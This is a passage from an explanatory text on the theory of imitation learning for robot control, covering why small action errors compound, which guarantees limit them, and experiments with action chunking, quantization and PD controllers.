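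The expert's advice hardly helps the learner find the good policy. At almost every junction, the expert's cost-to-go is 0 for both turns, because the expert can open whatever door comes next. The advice favours one turn over the other only at the junction just before the open exit, which could be any of 262,144 last junctions. The learner must therefore try or ask about on the order of 2^19 (524,288) routes, unless it learns the buttons of a million doors instead. A learner that has only demonstrations gets even less information.

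### Practising in states the learner can reach

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues start from this lower bound and look for conditions that exclude such tasks. They first show that the difficulty does not come from a shortage of demonstrations. Their method, STILE, assumes that the learner knows how the world responds to actions and can therefore calculate which states and actions each policy would produce. STILE compares every pair of policies and picks one whose states and actions are close to the expert's. The extra cost is at most three times the effective horizon times the distance between the expert and the closest available policy, plus a term that shrinks with more demonstrations. But a million policies would require about 500 billion comparisons, and in the pond example the distance for policy A is close to its maximum.

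The paper's more practical method, GUITAR, repeatedly learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's and improves the policy for that reward through practice. Its guarantee depends on how well the available policies can improve on one another. In the expert's states, the largest improvement that any action could make to the current policy may exceed the largest that an available policy could make. The policy completeness error, ε_Π, is the average of this difference for the worst combination of policy and reward. With enough demonstrations and practice, the extra task cost is at most about Tε_Π.

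This condition fits the problem better than distance from the expert, because it lets a policy act differently from the expert as long as it does equally well. It is still demanding. If each step costs at most 1, the bound is only informative when ε_Π is below 1, and a designer can't easily check every combination of policy and reward. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also point out that ε_Π doesn't measure whether any policy can recover from a mistake, which matters on the cliff road.

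The states where practice begins also matter. Earlier methods saved practice time by starting from states in the demonstrations, but this doesn't help if the learner can't reach those states. For example, a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from halfway through but be unable to jump high enough to start one. At the pond, practice on the clockwise path would never reveal that the other way is dry. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding states from a policy the learner can carry out, such as recordings of the same robot doing the task less well.

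One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the robot had to find another. GUITAR, which started practice from states on a route the robot could follow, was the only interactive method tested that solved the maze. Methods that started practice from the maze entrance or from the expert's states failed. The result shows how much useful starting states can help, but GUITAR's starting states came from the best policy available to the robot, so they revealed a lot about the solution. Behaviour cloning did poorly even when its training data included recordings from that policy.

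Learning from recordings alone also depends on which states they contain. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites a proof that no method using only recordings can avoid this dependence if the available policies don't include the expert's.

A designer can also let the policy stop when it is unsure. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this for policies moved to a new environment. Their method runs one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small group of other well-fitting policies would act differently. When no policy fits exactly, the method penalises disagreement with the demonstrations instead of forbidding it, and its guarantees weaken gradually as the misspecification grows. These guarantees cover only the task cost before the policy stops, so a walker that stopped at the edge of the pond would have no task cost even though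 it would never reach the bench.

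## Why can a small squared error lead to a large task cost?

Most guarantees so far depend on how often a policy disagrees with the expert, or on how much probability it assigns to the expert's exact actions. Continuous actions almost never match the expert's exactly, so designers train and test robot policies on the size of their errors instead.

On the narrow bridge, a small error led to a large task cost because the cost jumped from 0 to 1 at the edge. Simchowitz and colleagues exclude such jumps. In their tasks, the per-step cost lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the state and action do. They still find tasks in which a tiny squared error leads to a large task cost.

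### Two routes from action error to task cost

Simchowitz and colleagues derive two bounds from the second form of the performance difference lemma, which sums over expert states and uses the learner's cost-to-go, Q^π. If Q^π always lies between 0 and B, the gap J(π) − J(π*) is at most B times the expected number of disagreements in an expert run. If each step costs at most 1, B is at most T, which gives the T²ε bound again.

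The other bound requires Q^π to be Lipschitz in the action. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. In other words, its graph is nowhere steeper than K. Then

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ K × Σₜ E_π*[ ‖π(sₜ) − π*(sₜ)‖ ].

A small squared loss makes the right-hand side small, because the average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance. For example, if the squared loss is 0.0001, the average distance is at most 0.01, and the total distance over 100 steps is at most 1. If K is 2, the extra task cost is at most 2, out of a possible 100.

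### Why the 0-1 loss stays at 1

The first bound is of little use for continuous actions. Suppose the state is a number z between 0 and 1, and the expert's action is g(z), where g has a slope of at most 1. A learner that sees the expert's exact action in n random states can bring its typical error down to order 1/n, or about 0.001 for 1,000 demonstrations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is an expert of this kind for which the expected 0-1 loss is 1, however large n is.

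The proof builds g by adding up cosine waves of random heights, using more waves than there are demonstrations. Each demonstration gives one equation for the unknown heights, so infinitely many combinations of waves fit the data. In a new state, these combinations give a continuous range of possible actions, and any guess, even a random one, has zero probability of being exactly right. With a smoother expert, the squared error falls faster, but the 0-1 loss stays at 1.

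The Hellinger guarantee for log loss fails for the same reason. The problem disappears only if the designer knows enough about the expert's policy in advance. For instance, if the designer knows that g is a straight line, two exact demonstrations determine it.

Designers can also round actions into bins, as OpenVLA does, and train the policy to predict the right bin. More demonstrations don't remove the rounding error, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that it can grow exponentially over a run. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* gives conditions under which the damage grows only polynomially with the horizon. The system has to be stable, in a sense explained below, and the bin probabilities have to change gradually from one state to the next. Equal-width bins are safer for the second condition than a learned set of representative actions, which can violate it even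 when the rounding error on the demonstrations is small.

### Stable systems

The second bound is useful only if the learner's cost-to-go isn't too steep. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, offers a way to ensure this. Imagine running a system twice, with starting states s₁ and s′₁ and action sequences a₁, a₂, … and a′₁, a′₂, …. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

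‖sₜ₊₁ − s′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + Σₖ C ρ^(t−k) ‖aₖ − a′ₖ‖,

where k runs from 1 to t. (This C is a fixed number, not the per-step cost C(s, a).) With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, an action that is wrong by 1 moves the next state by at most 1, the one after by at most 0.8, then 0.64, and so on. The shifts add up to at most 5.

Many robots come close to this. A robot arm often receives a target position for its hand, and a fast built-in controller moves the hand there. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a controller makes the arm's response to position commands stable. The paper compares stability to recoverability because both limit the effect of one mistake.

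A system can be stable on its own under a fixed list of actions, or it can be stable when controlled by a policy that reacts to the state. In the second case, the actions in the formula are perturbations added to the policy's actions.

Suppose the system is stable with the learned policy in control, and the policy is Lipschitz with constant L. If one of its actions changes by an amount d, the later states shift by at most Cd(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = Cd/(1 − ρ) in total. The later actions shift by at most L times as much. Adding the direct effect of d, the total cost changes by at most d + (1 + L)Cd/(1 − ρ), which is no more than C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times d. That factor is therefore a valid K, and

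J(π) − J(π*) ≤ [C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)] × (total absolute action error on expert states).

With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, the factor is 3/0.2 = 15. A policy that is off by 0.001 at each of 100 steps has a total error of 0.1, so its extra task cost is at most 1.5. The factor doesn't depend on the horizon.

This result requires stability when the learner is in control, but the designer usually has reason to expect stability only when the expert is in control. Stability under the expert gives a similar bound through the first form of the performance difference lemma, but that bound uses the action error on states the learner visits, and the recordings don't measure that error.

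### Two systems with identical demonstrations

A learner can match a stable expert perfectly on the demonstrations and still be unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a pair of small systems. The state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the action is a pair (a, b). For one choice of their parameter, the next state is

- in system 1: x′ = 1.25x + 0.375y + a and y′ = −0.375x + 0.5y + b;
- in system 2: x′ = −0.9375x + 0.375y + a and y′ = 0.5y + b.

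Each system has its own expert. Expert 1 chooses a = −1.25x − 0.375y and b = 0.375x. Expert 2 chooses a = 0.9375x − 0.375y and b = 0. In its own system, each expert brings x to 0 in one step and halves y.

Now suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then choose a = −0.375y and b = 0, so x stays at 0 and y halves at each step. The two systems produce identical recordings, regardless of their number or length, and the recordings don't show how either expert would react if x were not 0.

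A linear policy that matches these recordings exactly must choose a = −0.375y + kx for some number k that the recordings leave open. At each step, x is then multiplied by 1.25 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.9375 in system 2. For x to shrink, k has to be between −2.25 and −0.25 in system 1, but between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in system 2. No value of k works in both. The best compromise is about −0.156, and even then x grows by about 9% per step:

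| Policy | Effect on x in system 1 | Effect on x in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Returns to 0 at once | Grows 2.19 times per step |
| Expert 2 | Grows 2.19 times per step | Returns to 0 at once |
| Copy with k = −0.156 | Grows 1.09 times per step | Grows 1.09 times per step |
| No action | Dies out | Dies out |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that doing nothing is safer than copying the expert faithfully. If system 1 starts slightly off x = 0 and receives no action, x rises to about 1.6 times its initial size and then decays toward zero. On its own, x would grow by 25% per step, but y responds to x and pushes it back. The expert's −0.375y term cancels that push, which does no harm because the expert also corrects x directly. The recordings show the cancellation but not the correction, so a learner that copies them cancels y's push without learning to correct x directly.

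### An exponential lower bound

So far, nothing moves the system away from x = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of states, where half of the runs begin. The expert's first action there is a curved function of the state, which the learner can only approximate from the data. The expert's action takes the system exactly to the origin, where it stays. A small error leaves the system with a small nonzero x, which then grows.

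Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The expert and the system are deterministic and smooth, with limits on their slope and curvature.
- The system is stable both on its own and with the expert in control.
- The learner has n expert demonstrations and doesn't know how the system responds to actions.
- The learned policy looks only at the current state. Its average action has a slope of at most L and a curvature of at most M, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

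The last condition covers smooth deterministic networks and Gaussian policies with a fixed σ. The training error is the root-mean-square action error at each step, added up over an expert run. Some method that meets these conditions achieves a training error of order ε_n, which shrinks as n grows. Yet for every such method, there is a system and an expert in the family for which the extra task cost is at least of order

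min{ 1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²) }.

The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at T = 100 and about 17,000 at T = 200. In one version of the task, ε_n is 1/n, so 10,000 demonstrations reduce the training error to about 0.0001. Leaving out constants, the extra task cost is then at least 0.013 for runs of 100 steps. For runs of 200 steps, the first term would be 1.7, so the ceiling 1/(ML²) may apply instead. Below the ceiling, lengthening the runs by 100 steps without raising the bound takes about 130 times as many demonstrations.

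The proof uses the fact that a smooth policy is almost linear near the origin, so it has some value of k there, and that value is wrong for at least one of the two systems. Adding the same noise in every state doesn't help, because if two runs of the policy start from slightly different states and receive the same noise, the noise cancels out of the difference between them, and the difference keeps growing.

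The learner could avoid the growth by copying the expert's reaction to y less faithfully, but for a smooth policy this adds an error of at least order 1/(ML²), which sets the ceiling. The large task cost occurs with a probability that doesn't shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, in tasks where the expert's own cost is always 0.

All of this is consistent with the T²ε bound. In half of the runs, the learner's first action is slightly wrong, which the 0-1 loss counts as a full disagreement. The expected number of disagreements per run is therefore about one half, and the bound allows an extra cost of up to T/2, or 50 for a run of 100 steps. Because the 0-1 loss counts an error of 0.0001 the same as any other mistake, the bound allows a large extra cost here without showing that one will occur.

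### Would a different training method help?

If the learner knew how the system responds to actions, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable. The bound with the factor C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) would then apply, and the exponential growth would disappear. In system 1, the learner could choose k = −1.25 and remove any error in x at once. Simchowitz and colleagues note that searching for stabilizing policies may take a lot of computation.

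A single experiment would also distinguish the two systems. If x starts at 0.01 with y at 0 and the learner does nothing, x becomes 0.0125 in system 1 and about −0.0094 in system 2. No recording contains this experiment, because the expert never has a nonzero x near the origin.

The theorem applies to squared loss, absolute loss and any other loss, because changing the loss can't supply the missing information. It also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded states, actions and costs to search for a policy with a low task cost, without trying actions in the system. Even a learner that knows the full cost function can't use it to identify the system, because the function is the same for every task in the family. The recorded costs don't help either, since they are 0 at every step in both systems. Methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations fail for the same reason,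 unless they let the learner try actions in the system.

### Systems that are unstable on their own

Some systems stay under control only because the expert keeps correcting them. A broomstick balanced on a hand is a familiar case. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result that puts no restriction on the learned policy. It may be jagged, use random noise in any way and remember the whole run so far. For every method that learns only from expert demonstrations, there is a smooth task where the extra cost is at least of order

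min{ 2^T ε_n, 1 }.

An error of one millionth can therefore reach full size in about 20 steps.

In the construction, the system enlarges and rotates any deviation at each step. The expert knows the rotation and cancels the deviation exactly. The learner can't infer the rotations from the demonstrations, which contain no deviations. Remembering earlier rotations doesn't help either, because the rotation changes at every step. With many dimensions, almost any correction the learner tries is nearly perpendicular to the deviation and can't cancel it.

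This argument works only when the state has enough dimensions. The theorem covers horizons up to e^(d/8)/2, where d is the number of dimensions, so it requires at least 30 dimensions for a run of 20 steps and 43 for a run of 100. With a single dimension, the learner has ways to avoid the large task cost.

### Policies that escape the first theorem

Suppose the state is one number x, and the learner doesn't know whether the next state is 2x + a or −2x + a, where a is the action. Near 0, a smooth deterministic policy behaves like a = kx, so each step multiplies x by about k + 2 in the first case and k − 2 in the second. At least one of these factors has an absolute value of 2 or more, so in that case x grows with each step near 0. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this growth, each of which breaks part of the fourth condition.

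A policy that depends on the time step can choose −2x at odd steps and +2x at even steps. One of the two is the right correction, so x reaches 0 within two steps and never exceeds four times its initial size. A policy with memory can instead infer the sign from how x responded to its previous action.

A policy that uses only the current state can choose between −2x and +2x at random. Each choice has a 50% chance of removing the error and a 50% chance of making it four times as large. After t steps, an initial error ε remains with probability 1/2^t, and if it remains, it has grown to 4^t ε. If the cost of a step can't exceed 1, the expected cost at any step is at most about √ε. For an initial error of 0.0001, this bound is 0.01, which is still 100 times the error. The theorem doesn't cover this policy because the two options move further apart as x grows, which makes the noise depend on the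 state.

The third way is to use a policy that is not smooth. The policy divides the sizes of x into bands, each reaching 16 times as far from 0 as the one inside it, and alternates between −2x and +2x from band to band. The wrong correction enlarges x until x enters the next band, where the policy applies the right one. This takes at most three steps, and x grows by a factor of at most 16. The bands near 0 are so narrow that the policy switches between the two corrections extremely often there.

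Versions of all three strategies also work on the tasks used for the main theorem. But for a broad class of randomised policies with smooth average actions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square task cost still grows by 5% per step until it reaches a level of order ε_n^q, for some q below 1. Because q is below 1, further demonstrations reduce the training error faster than they reduce this level.

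These results suggest a reason to use diffusion policies and action chunks even when the expert always acts the same way. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that disagreement between demonstrators explains little of these methods' success. A diffusion policy's randomness can depend on the state, and a policy that executes chunks doesn't react to the state at every step. But on the expert's states, none of these policies can have a lower worst-case squared error than the best smooth deterministic policy, so a designer who compares policies only by their error on demonstrations may see no reason to use diffusion or chunks.

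### Simulating the hard system

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a simulated version of system 1, with a milder parameter and two extra dimensions for the part that requires learning. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states, measuring the largest deviation in x. In this version, if a policy matches the expert on the demonstrations but ignores x, any error in x grows by a factor of 1.125 at each step, or about 34 over 30 steps.

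With behaviour cloning and squared loss, the deviation grew greatly over the run. During training, the validation loss fell while the cost of rollouts rose. Diffusion policies did better, and those that executed chunks of actions did better still, with no exponential growth in the deviation. A method by Block and colleagues also improved results by adding the same kind of noise to the states both in training and when the policy runs.

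Two untrained policies, one that chose actions at random and one that did nothing, beat all the trained ones. Both had larger deviations at first, but the system's own stability kept those deviations from building up. The comparison favors these two policies because the measure covers only x and leaves out how badly they copy the expert in other respects.

In the simulation, ordinary networks trained in the ordinary way failed as the theorem predicts. The system was designed to cause this failure, so the simulation can't show how often real tasks are like this. Demonstrations on a real robot usually include small deviations and the expert's corrections to them, whereas the recordings from systems 1 and 2 contain no such corrections.

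## What keeps small errors in continuous actions from growing?

### Demonstrations with small deviations

In systems 1 and 2, small errors grow because the recordings don't show how the expert responds when x is not 0. The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations in which x varies.

Suppose x varies randomly in the demonstrations of system 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Expert 1 responds to x with −1.25x, so a policy that responds with kx has a typical error of 0.01 × |k + 1.25|. The compromise k = −0.156 had no error on the old recordings, but its typical error is now about 0.011. If training reduces the error to 0.001, k must be within 0.1 of −1.25, and x then shrinks to a tenth of its size or less at every step. The deviations must be large compared with the training error, because if x had a standard deviation of only 0.0001, the compromise would have a typical error of 0.00011,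 which is already below 0.001.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their theorem, the states at every step after the first have a probability density p, and ln p has a limited slope within some convex region, which rules out very narrow distributions. All but a share ε of the states lie well inside this region. The expert keeps the system stable with constants C and ρ, and both policies are deterministic, smooth and bounded. If the training error is small relative to the spread of the states, the extra task cost is at most

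c × T × C²/(1 − ρ)² × (training error + √ε).

The training error is measured the same way as in their lower bounds. The factor c depends on the number of dimensions and on the size and curvature of the policies.

This bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. The system doesn't have to be stable on its own, so the theorem also covers tasks like balancing a broomstick. But the bound can be too large to be useful. With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and T = 100, the training error is multiplied by 2,500, not counting c. To bring the bound below 1, the training error would have to be under 0.0004 and ε under about one in six million.

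A designer can create this spread by adding noise while the expert demonstrates. The robot executes the expert's action plus a small random disturbance, the expert corrects for the disturbance at the next step, and the recording stores the action the expert intended. Laskey and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, DART, in 2017. In system 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the first coordinate of the action produces exactly the spread in the example, because expert 1 returns x to 0 at every step and the noise moves it away again. Simchowitz and colleagues note that Gaussian noise gives well-spread data when the system is fully controllable, meaning actions can push the state in any direction.

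Unlike DAgger, noise injection leaves the expert in control throughout, so a human driver feels the car respond. But the noise can spoil a demonstration. On the narrow bridge, where the robot falls if its foot lands more than 0.04 metres off target, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres would cause a fall in about 5% of demonstrations.

### Matching the expert's derivatives

Taylor series imitation learning, which Pfrommer and colleagues proposed in 2022, obtains similar information without moving the system off the expert's path. It changes the surrogate loss. In its simplest form, the loss also compares how the two policies' actions change with the state:

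‖π(s) − π*(s)‖ + ‖∇π(s) − ∇π*(s)‖,

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the state.

In systems 1 and 2, the derivative term distinguishes the two experts even in states where x is 0, because the derivative of a with respect to x is −1.25 for expert 1 and 0.9375 for expert 2. With this term, the compromise k = −0.156 has a loss of about 1.09 in system 1, and only k = −1.25 has a loss of zero.

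A first derivative predicts the expert's response only to small deviations, so the loss can include second and higher derivatives to cover larger ones. The main obstacle is obtaining the derivatives. Block and colleagues point out that the method needs the gradients of the expert's policy. A designer can compute these if the expert is a neural network or another program, but a person can't supply them. Estimating them from a person's actions would mean asking what the person would do in slightly different states, which again requires an interactive expert or noisy demonstrations.

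### Why do action chunks help?

A policy that responds wrongly to deviations does less harm if it responds less often. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple task. The state is a point (x, y), and each action is added to it. The expert always moves by (0, 1), so it goes straight up the line x = 0. The learner also moves up by 1, but it moves sideways by ε plus its current distance from the line. On expert states its error is only ε. In a rollout, x becomes ε, then 3ε, then 7ε, roughly doubling at each step.

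From here on, k is the length of a chunk or a delay. Now suppose the learner executes actions in chunks of length k. It uses x only at the start of each chunk, so x grows by a factor of about k + 1 per chunk instead of 2 per step.

Lazzati and colleagues compare this with a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but bases it on the state k steps earlier. If δₜ is the distance from the line at step t, then

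δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + δₜ₋ₖ + ε.

The earlier distance is smaller than the current one, so the sum grows more slowly. After 20 steps, the distances are:

| Policy | Distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|
| New action at every step, from the current state | 1,048,575ε |
| Chunks of 5 actions | 1,295ε |
| Chunks of 10 actions | 120ε |
| Delay of 5 steps | 250ε |
| Delay of 10 steps | 65ε |

The general theorem assumes a deterministic system in which a change in the current state or action never causes a larger change in the next state. The reward and the learned policy must be equally smooth. If every action in the chunk has an error of at most ε, the extra task cost is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k) ε, and the same bound holds for a delayed policy. An ordinary policy's extra cost can be of order 2^T ε.

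This is an exponential improvement, but the bound is still large. With T = 100 and k = 10, (k + 1)^(T/k) is about 26 billion, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2^T. The growth becomes polynomial only if each chunk takes up a fixed fraction of the run. Lazzati and colleagues report that when a robot arm moves almost exactly to the position each action specifies, the extra cost is only of order T²ε for an ordinary policy and at most of order T²ε/k with chunks or delays.

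The theorem also assumes that the policy can predict the expert's action k steps ahead as accurately as the expert's current action. This is plausible when nothing unexpected happens. But if a cup slips out of the gripper, a policy with a ten-step delay can't respond for ten steps.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunks to stability. While a chunk runs, the system receives a fixed list of actions, and if it is stable on its own, the effects of earlier errors die out. Simchowitz and colleagues also attribute the success of chunks in their simulation to the stability of each chunk. In both accounts, errors grow because of the way a policy reacts to its own recent deviations. The guarantee from Lazzati and colleagues requires only that the system not enlarge deviations by itself, but it grows with the horizon, while the one from Zhang and colleagues doesn't.

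### Chunks and delays in robot experiments

Lazzati and colleagues tested these ideas by training diffusion policies to predict 20 actions at once and then running the same networks in different ways. These are success rates on 90 LIBERO tasks and on three tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark with human demonstrations:

| Task | Single step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
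| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Part of the advantage comes from using earlier observations, not from limiting the growth of errors. When opening a drawer, the human demonstrator paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy needs an earlier observation to tell when to start pulling. Across the LIBERO tasks, the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from an observation ten steps old.

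This doesn't account for the whole difference. On several tasks, single-step and delayed predictions had about the same held-out error, but policies with chunks succeeded much more often. Across all 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a delay improved prediction and how much chunks improved success. They attribute the remaining difference on LIBERO to slower growth of errors. The advantage of chunks over single steps also shrank as training data increased, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. One would expect this if chunks mainly limit the damage from prediction errors.

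On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay does worse than chunks, but a delay drawn at random at each step does almost as well. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunk also works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, because with both chunks and random delays, the age of the observation used varies from action to action. Their ensembles of five separately trained networks raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. Three tasks on a real robot arm gave the same pattern as the simulations, with random delays matching or beating chunks.

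In these tests, policies also didn't need to commit to a plan. When the robot drew each action separately but used the same sequence of delays as a chunk, it succeeded in 93.5% of LIBERO runs and matched chunks on Robomimic. Park and Levine's simulated demonstrator, which was designed to follow random plans, may therefore exaggerate how much commitment matters on common benchmarks. However, the result may depend on the command rate. These robots received 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunks, perhaps because a person can't make a new decision that often, so neighbouring actions belong to the same decision.

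### Rounding actions into bins

When a policy learns rounded actions with log loss, the robot executes one representative action per bin, which can differ from the expert's action by up to a rounding error ε_q. The guarantee in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* assumes that the system is stable and that bin probabilities change gradually.

Here, a policy changes gradually if, for any two states a distance r apart, its random choices in those states can be paired so that they differ with probability at most κr, where κ is a constant.

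To see how the conditions work together, suppose the policy keeps choosing the bins it would have chosen on the expert's path. The only action errors are then rounding errors, which move the state by at most 5ε_q if C = 1 and ρ = 0.8. At that distance, the chance of choosing a different bin is at most 5κε_q per step, or 5κε_qT over the run. A different choice can add at most T to the task cost. For a stochastic expert and n demonstrations, the full bound is of order

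T √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + T²ε_q.

The first term is the usual one for log loss, and the second comes from rounding. With 256 equal bins between −1 and 1, as in OpenVLA's scheme, the rounding error can reach 0.004. If κ is 2 and T is 100, the chance of a different bin is then at most 0.04 per step. Over 100 steps these bounds add up to more than 1, which is too large to limit a probability. With 10,000 bins, the total chance is at most 10%.

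A deterministic policy can't meet the condition on bin probabilities, because near the edge of a bin a tiny change in the state can switch the action to the next bin. The paper therefore uses a weaker condition that ignores changes in the action of up to a few rounding errors. Equal-width bins satisfy it for a smooth expert, since similar actions fall into the same bin or neighbouring ones.

The T² term disappears if the expert also reacts weakly to changes in the state. In the system with C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, action errors of size d move the state by at most 5d. If the expert's action changes by less than a fifth of that movement, the change is smaller than the original error, and the deviation can't sustain itself. The theorem requires the expert's slope to be somewhat below 1/5. Many experts would exceed this limit, including Expert 1, whose slope is more than 1.

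The paper constructs stable tasks in which a learned set of representative actions gives an average rounding error of order ε_q on expert runs but an extra task cost of order T, even with unlimited data.

Another method in the paper avoids the smoothness condition by also learning a model of how the world responds to each bin. When a run starts, the policy acts inside this model, and the robot executes the resulting actions without further observations, so the policy never reacts to the robot's real deviations. The rounding term falls from T²ε_q to Tε_q, the best possible order for a broad class of methods that learn from rounded recordings. But the whole run is in effect one long chunk, so the method needs an accurate model and a system that recovers on its own. The paper suggests planning over shorter stretches instead.

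### The controller between the policy and the motors

The built-in controller that moves a robot arm to its target position also affects how far errors spread. A common type is the proportional-derivative controller. For a joint at position q with target a, it applies

torque = K_p (a − q) − K_d × (speed of the joint),

plus a term to offset gravity. K_p sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards the target, and K_d sets how strongly the controller damps its motion. An error ξ in the target adds K_p ξ to the torque, so a stiffer controller turns the same error into a larger push.

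Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculates how far such errors move the joint. If the errors are random and independent, with intensity σ², the joint's position varies around the expert's path with a variance of

σ² K_p / (2K_d).

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. For a robot with m joints, Seo defines failure as straying more than r from the expert's positions at any time and bounds its probability by

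2m(T + 1) exp( −r² / (2mΓ(L + g)) ).

L is the held-out loss, g allows for a higher loss in use, and Γ measures how much the controller and joints amplify action errors. The bound depends only on the product Γ(L + g), so a setting with twice the loss and a quarter of the amplification has a smaller bound.

In a simulation of a single joint, random errors of the same size were applied at every setting of stiffness and damping. The joint strayed too far in 1% of runs with low stiffness and high damping, and in 75% with high stiffness and low damping. The bound ranks these settings correctly but is far from tight, since it exceeds 1 even for the setting with low stiffness and high damping.

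Seo then trained policies to pick up and place a can in a simulator, using the same expert movements but recalculating the target positions for each controller. The averages over three training runs were:

| Stiffness | Damping | Held-out loss | Runs that strayed too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0.679 | 0% |
| High | High | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Low | Low | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| High | Low | 0.270 | 89.3% |

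The setting with the lowest held-out loss strayed most often. The losses are not entirely comparable, because the policies predicted different targets. A soft controller needs a larger gap between target and position to produce the same torque, so its targets can be harder to predict. Straying from the expert's joint positions is also different from failing to place the can. But Seo cites experiments by Bronars and colleagues (2026) in which soft, strongly damped controllers led to more successful policies despite a higher held-out loss.

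The amplification is harder to obtain than the loss. Multiplying the held-out losses in the table by K_p/(2K_d) correctly puts the two strongly damped settings first, but wrongly ranks the stiff, weakly damped setting ahead of the soft, weakly damped one. Seo gets the right order by using a loss measured closer to rollout conditions and by briefly disturbing an action of each trained policy during a rollout to measure how far the robot strays. This requires running the policy, but not until it fails.

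The theory also treats prediction errors as independent, but a policy that has drifted off the expert's path may keep making the same kind of error. Seo suggests replacing the error variance with a larger value in that case, but the designer would have to know how much larger.

### Policies that output controllers

Block and colleagues give the low-level controller a larger role. Their policy doesn't output a bare action for each step but a small controller consisting of a reference state s̄, a reference action ā and a matrix of gains K. The robot then executes

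ā + K(s − s̄).

The robot repeats the reference action when it is exactly at the reference state, and the controller's second term steers it back when it has drifted. The policy outputs these controllers in chunks, so the robot can correct small deviations during a chunk without a new prediction.

A separate program computes the gains from each demonstration before training. Block and colleagues assume that these gains make the system stable near the demonstrated path. If the designer has a smooth simulator of a system that feedback can stabilise, standard methods from control theory can compute such gains. For robots that take position commands, the built-in controller may already provide this stability. The expert no longer has to follow a stable policy, or even a fixed one, so this approach can handle demonstrations from people who sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on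 the right.

It also needs the policy's choices to change gradually with the state, a condition that *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* later adapted for binned actions. To achieve this, Block and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the states in training but leave the expert's controllers unchanged. In use, they add noise from the same distribution to the state the policy receives. With a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the true state by 0.01 changes the probability of any choice by at most about four percentage points.

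Many designers add noise only in training, so the policy learns to act on noisy states but receives clean ones in use. If noise is added in use as well, the policy acts as if it were in another state that could have produced the same noisy reading. Over many runs, these substitute states have the same distribution as the expert's states, so the noise doesn't systematically push the policy towards unusual behaviour. When a car is slightly to the left of a tree, the policy may choose the plan for passing on the right, but the controllers then steer the car onto the right-hand path. If the policy output only actions, without the controllers, the same switch could send the car into the tree.

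For a run of m chunks, the guarantee limits the chance that the learner's states or actions differ from the expert's by more than ε. Leaving out constants that depend on stability, the limit is

mε + W/ε².

W is the sum, over all chunks, of the average distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of controllers, measured on expert states. The guarantee pairs the two sets of runs separately at each step, so it doesn't ensure that whole runs match. It also weakens quickly as W grows. For ten chunks and W = 0.00001, the best choice of ε is about 0.013, and the limit is about 0.19. Reducing this limit tenfold would require making W a thousand times smaller.

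Block and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone flying in two dimensions, with demonstrations from a planning program. Learning the gains improved performance at every number of demonstrations and noise level they tried. A policy trained on one demonstration with gains and strong noise did better on average than one trained on ten demonstrations with neither, although the one-demonstration policy's results varied a lot between training runs. Strong noise without gains quickly made performance worse.

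## Does a lower held-out loss mean a better policy?

In Seo's experiment, the controller setting with the lowest held-out loss strayed from the expert's path most often. Designers still want to rely on held-out loss because each rollout on a real robot takes minutes and someone has to reset the objects afterwards. Experiments with robot arms and simulated cars show when held-out loss is reliable.

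### Four kinds of policy on one robot arm

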